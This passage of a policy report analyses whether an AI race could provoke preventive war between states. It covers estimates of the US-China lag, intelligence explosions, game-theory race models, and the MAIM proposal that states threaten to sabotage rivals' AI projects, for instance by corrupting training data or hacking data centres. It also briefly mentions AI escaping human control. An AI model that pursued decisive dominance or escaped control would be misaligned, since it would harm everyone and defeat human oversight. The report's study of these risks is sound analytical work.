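Other writers think war is much more likely. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the range and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, at the high end. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which could give others a rational reason to attack first. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming study by Coates that considers such an advantage unlikely, because too many technical conditions would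 have to hold at once. The two sides disagree mostly about the first of the four variables. A government that accepted the higher estimate would still have to ask whether an attack would work and whether it could survive the response.

### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch measured how long a Chinese model took to match the leading American model's score on an index that combines many tests.

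The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, estimated in December 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimate doesn't compare countries directly. But anyone can download and run an open model, so it suggests how long a lagging government might have to wait for one about as good as the leader's best public model, provided that companies keep releasing open models.

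Both estimates depend on test scores and on models that outsiders can examine. A company may have a better system it has not released, so the true gap could be longer or shorter. Neither estimate shows how long Belmor would take to match a system for finding missile lorries, since two models with similar scores in mathematics and programming might differ greatly at that task. Still, an average of seven months is a short time in military affairs.

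Theft could shorten an AI lead. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the leading companies are far from able to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their systems. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running what they steal.

That limit could matter a great deal, because a state that steals its rival's model can match its quality but may still be unable to run as many copies. If Belmor steals Arva's model but has a tenth of Arva's computers, it can run only a tenth as many copies. A few copies might be enough to test Belmor's decoys against Arva's tracking software, but they would not let Belmor keep up in a research race that depends on running millions of copies at once.

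### Whether a lead could feed on itself

A seven-month lead would be much more frightening if it grew. AI systems that are good at AI research could help build systems that are even better at it, and those could do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this cycle, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, might extend beyond software to computer hardware and chip factories.

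Suppose Arva is seven months ahead of Belmor when its AI systems become good enough to make its research five times as fast. Belmor reaches the same point seven months later, by which time Arva has made 35 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If both then continue at the faster pace, Belmor stays seven months behind, but the gap between their systems is as large as a lead of almost three years would have been before the speedup.

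The gap shrinks again if progress slows down, for instance because both sides run short of computing power or useful ideas. If Arva reaches a plateau after a year, Belmor reaches the same plateau seven months later. The lead is permanent only if the speed-up lasts long enough for the leader to do something irreversible, or if the leader can stop others from going through the same speed-up.

AI firms have already reported some feedback of this kind. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one important operation in training its Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. The main obstacle to larger gains is that speeding up one task doesn't speed up the others. If writing code takes up 40 percent of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, but experiments and everything else take as long as before, the whole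 project goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

Developers' impressions of their own speed are also unreliable. In a randomised trial that the evaluation group METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they thought the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to want measurements from outside the companies.

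Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. They also report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are opinions about a situation nobody has seen, and the experts are not specialists in factories or armies. But a government could still cite the survey as respectable support for believing in a sudden shift.

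### How fast software becomes military power

Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, points out that an AI system might produce a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would still need to build factories, set up production and make thousands of small decisions about how to use it. Soldiers or robots would then have to practise. Different parts of an army also have conflicting aims, which a better computer does not resolve. Fearon therefore suspects the greatest military benefit would go to whichever country used AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends on its government and society as much as on its AI.

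Cyber weapons avoid most of this delay because they don't need factories. Once Arva has software that finds flaws in Belmor's networks, it can run thousands of copies the same day, though it still has to get into the right networks and learn how they work.

An AI lead is useless if it ends before a state can exploit it. In this sense, the lead ends when the rival can blunt the new weapon, which may be long before or long after the rival's own AI catches up. In an invented example, Arva makes its breakthrough in month 0 and Belmor matches the software in month 7.

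| | Arva can use it | Belmor can blunt it | Arva's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon | Month 1 | Month 9, by finding and fixing its own flaws | 8 months |
| Tracking system with new satellites and drones | Month 36 | Month 25, with decoys and new routes | None |
| The same system, if decoys fail and Belmor needs its own drones | Month 36 | Month 43 | 7 months |

In the second row, Arva's breakthrough never gives it an opportunity to attack, because Belmor has its decoys ready eleven months before Arva has its drones. The third row shows that slow production does not always remove the opportunity. If both sides need three years to build the same thing, the side that starts seven months earlier also finishes seven months earlier.

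Arva could also buy the satellites and drones before it has the software. Its breakthrough would then turn them into a working system almost at once, as with the missile defence that Arva improved in an afternoon. Fearon's argument about factories is weakest in this case. A rival judging how soon it might be in danger should therefore look at what the leader has already built, as well as at its AI.

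Cyber weapons are quick to use, but Fearon doubts they could disarm a nuclear power by themselves. Damage to command systems would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. Each side might also suspect that the other had broken into its systems, which would make any complicated operation riskier to start. If both were equally exposed, this could slightly reduce the danger of war. Fearon worries more about a state that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its opponent's, at least in the short run.

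If Arva could block Belmor's launch orders for just a few hours, it might have enough time to attack Belmor's forces with the missiles it already had. It would not need any new factories, and an AI lead of a few months would be enough. But it would have to trust its survival to software it could never test against Belmor's real command system, and one submarine crew with standing orders to retaliate could defeat the plan.

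Estimates of how long all this would take depend partly on judgement. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, assumes that the major powers would need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely into their armed forces and economies. Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it regularly does in the private sector. But a company can overtake its competitors by releasing a new model, without building factories or holding military exercises, so the comparison fits cyber operations better than hunting submarines.

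### Why China might prefer to follow

Mueller thinks China might intend to copy American AI and put it to better use. If so, attacking the companies that develop it would cut off China's own supply, and espionage would be the priority, as he notes in Kreps and colleagues. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI system built by a private company, or use it effectively against them.

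*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries which adopt AI later but manage its risks better could overtake an early winner. A follower can see which uses of AI fail and avoid repeating those mistakes. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also report an argument that espionage could make any lead short-lived.

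China can follow the American lead only while it has access to models worth copying and enough time to copy them. If American companies greatly improved their security, or if their systems began to improve too fast for Chinese spies to keep up, waiting would start to look reckless. Chinese leaders would then have to change course with less time left to catch up or negotiate. A shortage of advanced chips could cause the same problem even if China had stolen every model.

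Evidence that China is content to follow is reassuring about the present, but it is a weaker guide to what China would do if following stopped working. American efforts to protect AI systems from theft could make that happen sooner. Those efforts may still be worthwhile, since the same security also keeps dangerous systems away from criminals and terrorists.

### What leaders believe

The evidence about actual leads and delays affects war only through how leaders interpret it. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that beliefs about how close AGI is and what it would do matter more for deterrence than the facts.

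Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI: attacks that nobody can defend against, a defence against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating another country's politics. A government that doubted three of these could still fear the fourth. A private company's progress could also alarm it. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military writings on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers who wrote them consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The Chinese government could therefore see an American company's announcement to investors as a military development.

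Burdette and Demelash, as Clark quotes them, think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, warns that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could persuade them that they have to attack, even though it could also help them prepare. Keeping them ignorant is hardly safer, because they might then find out suddenly, from a source that exaggerates. Telling them about the delays and countermeasures at the same time would help.

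RAND has run exercises to test how officials might react to future AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants played advisers who had to recommend a course of action to the US president. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company told them that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

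Participants could not simply accept either claim, so they first had to judge whether the technology was real. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI gives the first country to have it a lasting advantage. Their views on that advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who believed in the advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

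The exercise supports Mueller's view that beliefs matter, but it does not prove that the beliefs caused the choices. People who already distrust China may find it easier to believe that losing the race would be a disaster. The participants also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. Perhaps most usefully, the exercise showed that participants given the same scenario disagreed about what AGI was and how much time they had. A real government could reach a very different decision depending on which advisers it consulted.

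### Whether uncertainty or speed is the greater danger

Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, thinks the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. She argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that states get into wars by misjudging each other's abilities, intentions and limits. AI makes this worse because progress is hidden in software and data and can't be counted the way missiles can. She compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while each was still unsure how the other would behave.

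Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer, provided that governments can see enough of each other's progress from published test results and estimates of the computing power that companies use. Companies would not have to reveal their code. Once AGI arrived, it could also help prevent wars. A government considering a blockade, for instance, could use it to forecast how the other side would respond, and rival governments might come to share some of the same forecasts.

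Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem. He wrote in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would be able to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. During the Cold War, the two sides had many years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up ways of talking to each other. With AI, a state might think it had only weeks before a rival could neutralise its nuclear deterrent, and might feel that it had to strike even without good evidence. (Brundage calls this preemptive war, but it would be preventive.)

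Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the uncertain period very long. If Brundage is right about the pace of progress, that period is already nearly over, and there is much less to gain from shortening it.

Suppose each year of uncertainty carries a 1 percent chance of war. Over twenty years, the total risk is about 18 percent. A race that shortened the uncertain period to five years would reduce the total risk to about 5 percent. But if racing raised the yearly risk to 4 percent, the total over those five years would again be about 18 percent. Kreps's argument for speed therefore depends on how much racing raises the yearly risk.

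Kreps's argument also depends on states being open about their progress, which a race discourages. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She also hopes that AGI would improve forecasts, but Fearon objects that nobody has data from comparable wars to check such forecasts against. Two governments could receive the same wrong prediction and both act on it.

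Uncertainty does not always push states towards war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. Some bargaining models also imply that a state does better to wait when it can see a rival's programme but is unsure how much it will matter. But Rendall and colleagues describe a more dangerous kind of uncertainty. A state might not know that an enemy had already broken into its networks, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

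More openness would therefore help in some situations and do harm in others. Showing Belmor the test results could prevent a war if Arva's system is weaker than Belmor fears, but could convince Belmor to attack while it still can if the system is as strong as it fears. In the bargaining models, speed more consistently raises the risk of war, because a sudden shift leaves less time for concessions and countermeasures. This favours Brundage's view, unless faster progress also brings the kind of openness Kreps hopes for.

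### What models of the race assume

Several researchers have used game theory to study why countries might race towards AGI even if they would all be better off going slowly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets the larger benefit, but the other also gains something from using AGI later.

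The following simplified version uses invented numbers. Developing AGI first is worth 100 and being second is worth 40. If only one country hurries, it is certain to be first. Otherwise, each has an even chance. If the first country to develop AGI hurried, both countries suffer a loss of *C* from accidents and misuse. The table gives one country's average result.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival hurries |
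|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 70 | 40 − *C* |
| Hurry | 100 − *C* | 70 − *C* |

If *C* is 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 50, although both would have got 70 by going slowly. If *C* is 50, each country should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Going slowly gets it 70 instead of 50 if the rival goes slowly, and hurrying gets it 20 instead of −10 if the rival hurries. The outcome then depends on whether each trusts the other to go slowly.

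Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries tend to speed up when the benefit of being first outweighs the extra risk. When the risk outweighs the benefit, they may still speed up, but an agreement to go slowly becomes easier to maintain. In the model, both countries agree about the benefits and the risks. Real governments often disagree, and one that thought *C* was 20 would keep racing against one that thought it was 50.

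Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In the right-hand column of the table, hurrying is better by 30 however large *C* is, because the country suffers *C* either way. Tan finds the same effect in a model in which two players decide when to deploy an AGI system. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, and the player who deploys second gets almost nothing. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect when each player chooses to deploy.

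Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which a rational player deploys AGI even though it expects a net loss after counting the risk. A worse potential catastrophe enlarges this region, because it makes deployment more harmful without giving either player a reason to wait. He also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race. He proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm, or making the winner share the prize. The payment would have to equal the total loss to both players, because each otherwise counts only its own half.

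Tan says his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race already under way. His result also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a country cannot reduce the danger by holding back. If instead the loss were 50 when one country hurries and 90 when both do, a country facing a hurrying rival would get −10 by going slowly and −20 by hurrying, so it should hold back. The second is that second place is nearly worthless, which is the opposite of what a fast follower expects. If being second were worth 80 in the table, hurrying would bring an advantage of only 10.

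The suicide region in Tan's model concerns deploying AI first. The players can only wait or deploy, so the model does not forecast war. But if a government believed that being second meant losing its independence, it would probably look for a third option, and attacking the leading country is an obvious one.

Root (2026) includes hostile acts in the model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his basic game, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. He then adds powerful new weapons that might follow from AGI, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the situation less stable.

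Players who deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. This threat doesn't work if one breakthrough would let the winner escape punishment for good. So the belief that AGI would be decisive can undermine the usual reason for restraint between countries that have to keep dealing with each other.

In the last version of his model, Root adds the dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to more actors. He finds that these could give the United States and China a reason to cooperate against AGI's spread. Tan, for whom a greater shared danger changes nothing, seems to disagree, perhaps because the two are describing different dangers. Either country makes both safer by keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists, even if the other does less. But delaying the deployment of AGI achieves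 nothing if the other country deploys an equally unsafe system the next day.

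## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme

A government that fears losing an AI race can also try to damage the leader's programme. Some writers see this as a reason not to race. Others hope the threat of sabotage could restrain every country, much as the threat of retaliation has restrained nuclear powers.

### Why a race invites an attack

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a crash programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The following month, Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reasons for racing to build AGI also give rivals a reason to attack.

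The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have to act before it was finished, because afterwards they could no longer resist.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war, and none of them helps the state much. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the state would have little need to hurry. The state might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or rivals might expect to win, which would mean the race was close and the state could lose.

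Katzke and Futerman adopt the racers' assumptions only for the sake of argument. An official who expects AI to shift power gradually can reject their conclusion, but then loses the best reason for racing. The argument is weaker against a government that wants dominance for its own sake, because such a government might accept the danger.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also count preventive war among the risks of a race, especially if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. But they think carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative to racing.

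### The proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for such deterrence, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, which discourages all of them from making one.

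They argue that no great power would tolerate another state's bid for superintelligence. If the leader controlled its superintelligence, it could dominate everyone else. If it lost control, the AI could endanger everyone, including the leader. A rival would therefore have reason to interfere even if it trusted the leader's intentions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. It gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade's worth of AI development would take a year.

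States could respond to a threatening project with increasingly severe measures:

- *espionage*, such as reading developers' messages or hacking their phones;
- *covert sabotage*, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often;
- *open cyberattacks* that delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power;
- *physical attacks* on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
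- *wider hostilities*, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project for long. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it.

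They accept that states would have to work to keep this arrangement stable. They recommend that governments tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how they might escalate. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities and to develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need bombs. Inspections could help governments avoid sabotaging ordinary AI services. Governments should also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which threats might not deter.

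The most unusual condition is that states should agree not to fortify their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends making the American AI industry more resilient.

### A prediction and a recommendation

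Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and they recommend preserving it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that Hendrycks and colleagues' paper doesn't clearly separate the claim from the recommendation.

The evidence for the first claim is mostly about what states could do. Their intelligence agencies are good at hacking, AI companies have weak security, and data centres are large and exposed. This shows that AI programmes are vulnerable, but not that anyone is holding back because of the threat, which deterrence requires.

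In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. They mean this as evidence of the danger, but it also suggests that the threat of sabotage is not deterring those companies. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asks why governments have not already threatened or sabotaged each other's AI projects, apart from restricting exports. A defender could answer that no project has come close enough to dominance, but MAIM would then be a forecast of how states will behave.

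Governments do not seem to have adopted this thinking either. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In July 2025, four months after the MAIM proposal appeared, the White House published an AI Action Plan calling it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. That goal is hard to reconcile with the restraint that MAIM is supposed to produce, though the plan was not a reply to the proposal.

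The case for adopting MAIM as policy depends only partly on the forecast that states will sabotage each other's AI programmes. If they are likely to do so anyway, agreed limits could make the sabotage less dangerous. If they are not, adopting the policy might lead them to see data centres as targets.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently.

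| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards AI dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack has begun | Before the feared harm |
| What the response destroys | Cities or military forces | Part or all of an AI project |
| What the target can still do | Fire any weapons it has left | Retaliate with almost all its forces |
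| What a state gives up by holding back | The chance to attack | The chance to be first |

Timing matters most, because a state that relies on sabotage must act before its rival succeeds. After that, the rival might be able to prevent any sabotage. The state must therefore act on a forecast of its rival's progress, whereas a state with a secure second-strike capability can wait until it is attacked. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because MAIM is meant to create stability through the threat of striking first.

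Hendrycks and Khoja reply that people should not judge MAIM as retaliation, and compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is better but not reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the campaign against it grew into a regional war within six months of their essay.

MAIM's threats are easier to believe than nuclear ones because hacking a data centre would kill few people and need not lead to the destruction of the country that ordered it. But because the attack would be milder, a determined rival has less to fear from it.

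### How the threat could bring on an attack

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns of a spiral in which each side decides to attack first because it expects the other to attack its AI project. This resembles the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but Belmor's hackers can still wreck Arva's AI project after Arva wrecks Belmor's. Striking first therefore gives Arva little protection, unless Belmor's hackers depend on the AI that Arva destroyed.

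If Belmor threatens to sabotage any intelligence recursion it detects, Arva also has a reason to hide its work and finish quickly, perhaps by skipping safety tests that Belmor might notice. Belmor can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack on weaker evidence.

Belmor may also lose its means of attack while it waits. Suppose its threat depends on a software flaw that gives it secret access to Arva's networks, and Arva has a 10 percent chance each month of finding and closing that access. The chance that the access still works after a year would be only 28 percent, so Belmor would feel pressure to use it before losing it. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to be common knowledge, but Belmor could not reveal this access without losing it.

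Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence carries such dangers. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that clearer communication would help. This is a good defence of talks and inspections, but a weaker one of the advice to prepare more cyberattacks on AI projects, because those preparations would give each side more intrusions to discover and misread.

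### What a rival can see

Arnold's main objection is that states cannot observe AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. A state that counts chips and data centres may miss advances in software. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts, and intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying can look like an attempt to steal the technology, and a state may spread false information about its own progress.

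Even good intelligence could lead a state to sabotage the wrong projects. Suppose Arva carries out 50 large AI projects, only one of which is a bid for dominance. Belmor's spies have a 90 percent chance of recognising that one, and wrongly suspect 10 percent of the others. On average, they will suspect about six projects, about five of them harmless. If Belmor sabotages every project it suspects, most of its attacks will be mistakes, and it will still have a 10 percent chance of missing the dangerous one.

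Hendrycks and Khoja answer that weak security at AI companies makes spying easy for now, and that the threat of sabotage could later persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state has to know that its rival has crossed a line before it can threaten sabotage, but it needs the inspections to find out. The argument is not fully circular, since spying could give a state a rough picture and enough leverage to ask for inspections, but it depends on that initial spying continuing to work.

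In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney concluded from this that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that other governments can see what they are doing. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so companies would need defences that stop terrorists and criminals but let foreign intelligence services in.

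Arnold's objection therefore still holds, though inspections could weaken it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor information is a problem for every plan to manage an AI race, but a bad estimate does more harm when the planned response is sabotage.

### Where to draw the line

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the line a rival must not cross: it must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, other states must be able to tell when somebody has crossed it, and they must be able to explain it clearly. He thinks MAIM fails all three.

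An intelligence recursion may come too late to serve as the red line for sabotage. If it took only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, other states might not react in time. A rival could also approach a recursion gradually. If AI did half of a company's research one year, three-quarters the next and 99 percent the year after, no single step would look like a bid for dominance. A company that kept a few people to approve the AI's decisions could claim it had never crossed the line.

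Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier limits. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

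That example shows that a state can be vague about how it will respond. But everyone notices a blackout, while the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened in AI research. The power grid may also have survived for reasons unrelated to nuclear threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage could warn a rival that it has gone too far. But under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert attacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which hides the attacker's work. If Arva's engineers think a failed run was bad luck, they have received no warning. Open attacks would give a clearer warning but carry a greater risk of retaliation.

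Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the assembly of enough of them to train the most capable models. Other states could detect this more easily and would have more time to respond. But a line there would also delay many harmless uses of AI, and a state would have to threaten to attack over a factory or data centre that had not yet produced anything dangerous. The objection about vague lines is strong against MAIM as first proposed, and earlier limits could answer it only by forbidding much more than a bid for dominance.

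### How much sabotage would achieve

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work reliably, since a state could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy of the model. If they save a copy every day, sabotage they notice at once sets them back a day, but sabotage that goes unnoticed for a month might set them back a month. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both programmes continued more slowly.

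When both sides sabotage each other, the order of the race may not change. Suppose Arva is 12 months from a recursion and Belmor is 19. If Belmor sets Arva back by six months, Arva still gets there a month earlier. If Arva then does the same to Belmor, it regains its seven-month lead.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises the problem that a state that voluntarily stops its AI project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If sabotage destroys only the project, the state should race, because it has a 20 percent chance of winning and is otherwise no worse off than if it had stopped. To deter the state, sabotage would have to impose an extra loss of at least 25, or about 5 if sabotage were 95 percent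 reliable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a project. A state that fears it must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If a rival threatens to sabotage only the riskiest methods, the state may choose safer ones. They also stress that AI is vulnerable today because a powerful state could block the supply chains for the best chips for months or years.

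The point about chips is strong, but the most obvious target would be Taiwan, which is central to making them, and an attack there could start a war by itself. The rest of the reply is a partial concession to the objection, because a threat that only slows a rival is much weaker than one that assures a "malfunction".

Arva might still do better by stopping if Belmor stopped too. If a world in which neither side raced were worth 30 to Arva, it would prefer that to the 20 it could expect from racing. Belmor's promise to stop too would then do more to persuade Arva than the threat of sabotage. Schelling thought nuclear threats needed a similar assurance.

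### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that governments would believe the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which restates their argument, points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and might start a war over an ambiguous report.

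The target could also try to deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might threaten massive retaliation, strengthen its data centres and conceal its progress. Delaney adds that the United States might not be able to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a strike meant for a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war.

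Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression. They argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that sabotage could be a proportionate response. They expect other governments to agree as they come to understand the danger. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Norms may well change, but the argument assumes that both sides will agree on who is the aggressor. American leaders might sincerely regard their project as a way to cure diseases or protect democracy. They would then see a Chinese attack on it as unprovoked, no matter how clearly China had explained its reasons.

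Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, as TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* points out, so the United States could not deter Russian sabotage by threatening an important Russian AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a state in this position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems.

The objection about credibility is weakest against espionage and covert hacking, which states already practise, and strongest against missile strikes. This is a problem for MAIM, because the measures a government would most readily take would probably delay its rival least.

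### Three uncertain steps

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims and gives his own rough probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

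Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its proponents predict. They also imply a 17 percent chance, which Delaney does not calculate, that China delays the American programme and the United States refuses to back down. This might mean years of hacking on both sides or war.

The two outcomes share their first two steps, so making China more willing to act raises the chance of both. If the second probability rose from 60 to 90 percent and the others stayed the same, the chance of the United States backing down would rise to about 38 percent, and the chance of a continuing confrontation to about 25 percent. In practice, the other probabilities might change too. The United States might race less if it expected sabotage, and China might hold back if it expected the United States to fight.

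Delaney thinks reasonable people could still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM. Someone who believes humanity needs a long delay to learn how to control superintelligence might accept some risk of war to get that delay. Someone who thinks control is easier, or that MAIM is more likely to lead to nuclear war, would have much less reason to take that risk.

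## Ways to reduce the pressure to strike first

A government considering an attack has to weigh what it would gain and lose by attacking, and what will probably happen if it waits. Other states can try to change each of these. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI programmes into protection, threats and reassurance. Protection makes an attack achieve less, threats make the attacker expect to lose more, and reassurance makes waiting look safer. The same division works for attacks on nuclear forces.

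### Making an attack achieve less

The oldest remedy is to make nuclear weapons harder to destroy, for example by hiding and moving them. Fearon, in the same collection, also recommends backup communications and secure control systems, which would be worth having even against current technology.

Hiding missiles better can reduce the pressure to strike first in a crisis when building more of them would not. In an earlier example, Arva's new software left Belmor with 25 surviving missiles out of 100, instead of 40. Belmor could get back to 40 by building 60 more missiles, if a quarter of its larger force still survived. But Arva would then face 160 missiles if Belmor struck first and 40 if Arva did, so it would still do better to strike once it thought an attack more than 25 percent likely. If Belmor instead spent the money on better hiding places, so that 40 of its original 100 missiles survived,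 Arva's threshold would go back up to 40 percent.

The main drawback of better-protected forces is their expense. Some ways of protecting them also make weapons harder to control. Fearon mentions that a state could program weapons in isolation before launch, so that they would need no contact with anyone afterwards, and calls this dangerous.

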